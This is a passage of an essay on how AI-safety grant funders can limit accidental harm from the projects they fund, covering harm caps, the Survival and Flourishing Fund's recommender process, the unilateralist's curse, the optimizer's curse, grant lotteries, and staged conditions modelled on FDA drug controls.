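Only the cap uses the chance of harm, which nobody can work out from the scores. But it treats a 12% chance of a minor setback like a 12% chance of a disaster, so a fund should add a second, much lower cap for very large harms. The exact figure is also arbitrary. The reward-model proposal, with its 18% chance of net harm, fails a 15% cap and passes a 20% one. Even so, an average plus a cap seems the best default, with any single alarm leading to a closer look instead of a rejection.

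In the Long-Term Future Fund's early years, any manager could veto a grant. A manager later described the fund's philosophy as backing projects that at least one member was excited about, with a high bar for vetoing a colleague's favourite.

### Money that follows the keenest reviewer

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has built a version of the champion rule into its software. Its reviewers, called recommenders, don't vote. They draw a curve for each applicant, called a marginal utility function, which gives the value of one more dollar after the applicant has already received a certain amount. The process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) set out when it announced that year's results, and which one recommender has described in more detail, goes roughly like this:

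1. Each recommender enters the value of an applicant's first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.
2. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs.
3. The software goes round the recommenders in turn. At each turn, $1,000 goes to whichever applicant that recommender values most at that point.
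4. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and change their curves, and the software runs again.
5. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

The fund said in its announcements for 2023, 2024 and 2025 that the system generally favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that all of them are excited to fund.

Suppose three recommenders direct $12,000 each. One values the toolkit's first dollar at 10, while the other two think the toolkit is dangerous and enter zero. All three value the archive's first dollar at 6. The value of each additional dollar falls linearly, reaching zero when a project has received $100,000. The first recommender's $12,000 all goes to the toolkit, and the other $24,000 goes to the archive. Entering zero keeps the two objectors' own money out of the toolkit but doesn't stop the first recommender from funding it.

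In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a synthetic mean recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are the equal-weighted average of everyone's. Its value for the toolkit's first dollar would be 3.3, the average of a ten and two zeros, and it would give all $36,000 to the archive. With more money, it would also fund the toolkit once the archive had about $44,000, because the toolkit's average is above zero. An average reflects danger only if the people who see the danger can enter negative numbers. The synthetic recommender also controlled only about a tenth of the money the fund recommended in 2025 ($3.58 million of $34.33 million).

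Recommenders who object to a grant can argue against it in the discussions and publicly disown the recommendation afterwards. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), at least two recommenders disowned the grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which still got a recommendation of $119,000.

This system takes more risk when money is plentiful. In a round that gave out $9.6 million, one recommender thought that any recommender deciding alone would have returned a substantial part of the budget. Together they spent nearly all of it, because the software combined everything that any one of them considered better than nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give out $20 million to $40 million across its 2026 rounds.

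### Does a lone champion know something?

The case for the champion rule is that committees prefer safe, unobjectionable work, so the best ideas often have one passionate supporter and several doubters. Some science funders therefore give reviewers a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer save a proposal the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has done so since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation proposes trials.

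Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, compared ways of choosing among 10,625 papers that the AI conference ICLR had rejected. For each year, Wang added hypothetical places equal to 10% of the papers accepted and filled them by different rules. One rule picked papers whose top score was unusually far above the second-highest, after allowing for the average. Another picked the papers with the best average scores, and these later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher for citations (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Picking papers with a lone supporter did about as well as a lottery.

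This is evidence against the champion rule, but it isn't conclusive. Reviewers can give many high scores but only one golden ticket, so they may save the ticket for a subject they know well. Wang also notes that directors at ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, tend to choose proposals that divide reviewers, without significantly worse short-term results. Citations also don't measure harm. Still, an alignment fund that uses the champion rule accepts more danger in the hope of more insight, and there is little evidence so far that the rule provides it.

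### Five careful funders, one bad project

An applicant needs only one funder to say yes. Even if every funder uses a sensible rule, together they can behave like a panel in which one champion is enough. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem. If a project is harmful, and each of N funders independently has a probability p of mistaking it for a good one, then

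> chance that somebody funds it = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a project would do one unit of harm, and each funder's estimate is right on average but has a standard error of one unit. One funder will then think the project is good 16% of the time. The table shows what happens with five such funders, and what happens to a project that would do one unit of good:

| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
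| --- | --- | --- |
| One funder, with no others | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | Over 99% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Nobody is selfish or biased, but the project goes ahead because the decision depends on the most optimistic of five honest estimates. The last row shows the same curse in reverse, with the most pessimistic estimate blocking most of the good projects.

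Funders who can't hold a vote can each raise the estimated value they require before funding a project. In a model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two funders should require an estimated value of 0.54 units, and each of four should require 1. With four funders and a threshold of zero, a harmful project gets funded half the time. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts that to 9%, while a good project still gets funded 94% of the time.

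The formula assumes that funders make independent mistakes, but alignment funders share sources and advisers just as their reviewers do, so five of them may be equivalent to only about two independent ones. That weakens the curse, but it also makes a majority vote less useful, because most of the voters may make the same mistake. Also, a funder that stopped considering training methods because it thought them dangerous wouldn't normally vote on a new one, so the remaining voters would be too favourable.

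Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that mavericks have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. They reply that people may remember the successes better. For every Ellsberg there may be several people like Thomas Austin, who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859 to remind him of home and started an infestation. An alignment funder could reasonably back a proposal that others consider a waste of money, since the worst likely result is waste, but if others consider it dangerous, the funder should find out why before paying.

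### Reasons that other funders keep to themselves

Donors have difficulty finding out whether other funders have already rejected a project. A Long-Term Future Fund manager has explained that funders often can't publish their reasons for a rejection, because the reasons include private information, or because publishing them would start a quarrel or put off future applicants. So a donor who comes across a promising unfunded project may not know that two funds have already rejected it.

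The manager gave anonymised examples, and other funders later supported many of the projects:

- One application had fashionable language and several endorsements, but the managers couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research.
- Another funder had turned down a project in a sensitive field because of serious doubts about the leader's competence.
- Some applicants had a record that included credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data.
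- Some donors had paid for projects because they were sure the Long-Term Future Fund would approve them. It had already rejected several.

In one case the caution was a mistake. A manager had noticed some mildly worrying things in an applicant's history and was looking into them when another funder made the grant, apparently without the same checks. The manager later followed up and was fairly sure none of the worries had come true.

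A rejection should worry the next funder less if the first fund turns down most proposals. Suppose 10% of proposals are harmful, and a fund rejects 80% of those and 40% of the rest. A proposal it has rejected then has an 18% chance of being harmful, and one that two such funds have independently rejected has a 31% chance. But if a fund is so short of money that it rejects 95% of harmful proposals and 90% of the others, a proposal it has rejected has only a 10.5% chance of being harmful. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers rejected most proposals because they thought the results wouldn't justify the cost, not because of any danger.

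An applicant should therefore have to list the funders who said no and let the fund contact them. Each funder need only say whether concern about harm contributed to its decision. That avoids repeating gossip, though the answer would also have counted against the applicant whose record turned out to be fine.

### The proposal that looks best

A single funder choosing among many proposals can also be misled, even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than estimated, because a high estimate is partly luck. If three proposals are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard error of one unit, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. With 30 such proposals, it will be about 2.

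The disappointment shrinks as the proposals' true values move apart, though more slowly than the first paper suggested. For three proposals whose true values are one unit apart, Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction gives an average disappointment of 0.54 instead of the first paper's 0.22. The funder picks the best proposal 73% of the time.

A proposal can reach the top of an alignment fund's list because it is excellent, or because reviewers happened to underestimate its harm, for example by missing how the work would spread to commercial products. A fund that gets ten times as many applications will find more excellent proposals, but also more whose harm reviewers have underestimated.

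Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In its simplest form, it pulls each estimate towards the value of a typical proposal:

> adjusted score = typical score + reliability × (panel's score − typical score)

Reliability here is the inter-rater reliability of the panel's average score. If the typical score is 1 and a panel gives a proposal 4 with a reliability of 0.4, the adjusted score is 2.2. A proposal that scores 3 with a reliability of 0.8 gets 2.6 and moves ahead. This adjustment tends to favour proposals like the archive, whose effects are easy to judge, over proposals like the training method. A fund that starts from a typical backfire rate when estimating the chance of harm has already made part of this correction and shouldn't repeat that part.

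### The case for taking more risk

Some people think funders already worry too much about accidental harm. One critic who had dealt with several funders argued that bad policy ideas rarely become law, because lobbyists, officials and journalists all get a chance to attack them. The critic's example was a 2022 campaign for Congress by a candidate from the same circles as these funders, which had looked like a big gamble but did not turn concern for the long-term future into a party-political issue. The critic also thought that funders judged risk by general impression, without specific scenarios or probabilities, and almost never considered the risk of doing nothing. A Long-Term Future Fund manager replied that the rejected projects hadn't seemed to have a large upside either, and that the managers had no time to analyse every risk in detail.

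A defender of bolder funding compared it to investing in start-ups, where one enormous success pays for 99 failures, and put some numbers on the disagreement. In the first of two imaginary portfolios of 100 projects, one project does 1,000 units of good and four do 100 units of harm each. In the second, two do 1,000 units of good and three do 1,000 units of harm. The rest do nothing. Now suppose a careful filter would stop half of the harmful projects but also a quarter of the best ones:

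| Portfolio | Fund everything | Use the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harms much smaller than the best successes | +600 | +550 |
| Harms as large as the best successes | −1,000 | 0 |

The defender's intuition that the best projects are much better than the worst are bad could well be true of fellowships, conferences and small research grants, and the filter would then be a mistake for them. The intuition is much less convincing for a method that large companies might adopt, because the wide adoption that would make it a great success for safety would also speed up AI the most. The critic's argument about policy doesn't apply here either, because companies can use a published training method without a legislature's approval. A fund could sensibly take risks on most applications and be strict only with the few that propose such methods.

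### Drawing lots

Reviewers can't reliably rank proposals near the cutoff, so some funders choose among them at random. In one scheme, the Health Research Council of New Zealand selects at random from the proposals that have passed peer review. Wang reports that applicants favour this by roughly two to one.

A lottery works well when picking the wrong proposal only means missing a slightly better one, but not when some proposals are dangerous. Suppose 20 proposals pass an ordinary quality review. Eighteen are worth 2 units each, and two would do 15 units of harm each. A random grant is worth only 0.3 units on average, and if one more of the good proposals were equally harmful, the average would fall to −0.55. If a few days of extra checking removed one of the original two harmful proposals, the average would rise to 1.1. The fund should put its effort into checking first and draw lots only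 among proposals that pass the cap on harm.

A lottery also gives funders a comparison group, which matters more here than in medicine. If a fund draws 20 winners from 40 sound proposals, and two years later companies are using the ideas from six of the winners and five of the losers, the grants probably made little difference to whether those ideas spread. Alignment funders have no other way to measure counterfactual effects nearly as well, although with such small numbers they would need to combine several rounds.

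### Conditions

A fund can also say "yes, if". Approval doesn't end a regulator's assessment of a drug. As new evidence comes in, the FDA can change the drug's label, require more studies, restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply it or, rarely, take it off the market. Here is how a fund might adapt such controls for the invented training method:

| Condition | Closest control on drugs | What the fund might require |
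| --- | --- | --- |
| Staged payment | Small trials before large ones | The fund pays for a pilot on a larger model, then decides about the rest. |
| Stopping rule | Withdrawal from sale | Payments end if general performance rises more than half as much as the safety score. |
| Review before publication | Approval before sale | Two outsiders read the paper 60 days before release and can delay it. |
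| Limited release | Restricted-use programmes | Independent testers get the code under an agreement, and everyone else gets a summary. |
| Follow-up study | Required trials after approval | An outside team checks by the end of 2028 which companies use the method. |

Staging can be worth a lot. The training method's score of 3.5 assumes a 25% chance of spillover. Suppose the pilot has a two in three chance of lowering that estimate to 10% (a score of 8) and a one in three chance of raising it to 55% (a score of −5.5). A fund that stops after a bad result has a two in three chance of scoring 8 and otherwise scores 0, for an average of 5.3. However, the researcher may take the idea to another funder. If that happens after half of the bad results, the average is 4.4.

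Limited release suits some projects better than others. Someone who finds a jailbreak can tell developers privately and publish after they have fixed it. Limited release works less well for a training method, because the people best placed to use it to improve safety are employed by the companies that would also put it in products. Giving it only to them would have almost the same effect as releasing it publicly.

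The fund can't recall a published method, so the final payment should come only after the outside review.

### Whether such controls work for drugs

Even a regulator with legal powers has a mixed record of getting its conditions met on time. Under accelerated approval, the FDA allows a drug onto the market based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must confirm the benefit in later trials. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* covers approvals from 2012 to mid-2021 and reports that companies had a median of 3.5 years to finish these trials. Of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021, 54 were late.

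Bad results also led to little action. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* follows 86 required trials of treatments for diseases other than cancer. Companies fulfilled 69 of the requirements, so the trials do mostly happen. Nine trials failed to confirm that the drug worked, affecting eight approved uses. Only one of those uses ended because of the failure, more than 11 years after approval. (Three of the others kept their approval because different trials succeeded.)

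There is less evidence on restricted use. For certain dangerous drugs, the FDA requires a programme that may include registering patients, certifying doctors or testing blood before each prescription. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* counts 63 drugs or drug classes with such programmes in May 2023 and says the evidence on whether they work is mixed. A government inspector had questioned them in 2013. European researchers rarely publish tests of similar measures. *A review of studies evaluating the effectiveness of risk minimisation measures* (Vora, Artime and colleagues, 2018) found only 19 suitable studies among 872 entries in the European register.

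Restrictions have sometimes worked, as when European regulators limited the use of cilostazol, a drug for poor circulation in the legs. *Effectiveness of risk minimization measures for the use of cilostazol* compares its use before and after the restrictions in four countries. It reports a marked fall in prescriptions overall, and fewer to patients with the heart conditions that made the drug dangerous. Some of the fall began while regulators were still reviewing the drug, so the publicity may have contributed.

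A fund has less power than the FDA, so it should expect worse compliance with anything it requires after the last payment. It would do better to pay an outside team for the follow-up study than to rely on a researcher who has moved on to another project. Before it knows the result, it should also write down what it will do if the result is bad.

### What alignment funders do now

Alignment funders use a few arrangements that look like these controls, but mostly for other purposes. Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme whose largest funder was Tallinn, split its awards into two tranches. One AI safety litigation project got $220,200 of its $404,200 in the first tranche. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which listed the awards, did not describe any check for harm between the tranches.

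The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes small advance payments, called speculation grants, before its recommenders have finished. Applicants keep the advance even if the recommenders later suggest less, so these grants speed up good projects more than they restrain bad ones. In 2025 the fund also made about $9.7 million of its recommendations conditional on the recipient raising money elsewhere. This condition helps a little against the unilateralist's curse because at least one other donor has to agree to fund the project, but it doesn't help if that donor takes the fund's pledge as proof that the project is sound.

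One possible condition, a commitment to open-source development, could increase spillover because it is the opposite of a limited release. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may require stricter commitments of this kind from companies outside the US, UK, Canada and Australia to satisfy American charity law.

When grantees reapplied, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers looked at what their earlier grants had produced, and turned down people who had produced nothing and given no explanation. This works as informal staged payment, though it mainly catches failure. No large alignment fund seems to have a published rule for reviewing results for harm before release, or for checking afterwards who used them.

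### A record for each grant

A fund can learn whether its harm forecasts are any good only if it writes them down before it knows the answer. For the training method, which fails the 15% cap, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Decision and rule | Pilot only. The full grant passed on its average score but failed the cap. |
| Forecasts | Five separate estimates, before and after discussion, of the chance that a large developer adopts the method by the end of 2028, with the full grant and without it |
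| Sizes and weights | Benefit 40, spillover 30, false assurance 10, harm weight 1, estimates combined by the mean |
| Main objection | The sceptic who gave −4 expects a start-up to adopt the method within a year. |
| Other funders | One refused, partly because of concern about harm. |
| Conflicts of interest | A sixth reviewer used to work with the applicant and gave no score. |
| Conditions | The stopping rule, the date of the outside review and who will carry it out |
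| Resolution | A named person, with no stake in the grant, checks each forecast in January 2029. |
| Outcome | Blank until then |

The fund should keep the same record, apart from the conditions, for proposals it refuses.

Records like this can show whether a whole panel is too optimistic long before they can rank individual reviewers. Suppose a fund resolves 40 questions about adoption, to which its reviewers gave an average probability of 20%. About eight of the events should happen. If 14 do, the reviewers are probably underestimating adoption, because accurate forecasts would lead to a result that high only about 2% of the time. (If the events tend to happen together, for instance because one company starts adopting everything it reads, the fund needs more questions.)

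The records would be even more useful if funders shared them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already lets recommenders publish their own inputs, as long as they protect applicants' privacy and don't identify colleagues who want to stay anonymous. If five funds each resolved 40 questions a year in the same format, they would have 200 results to learn from after one year, instead of the five years each would need alone.
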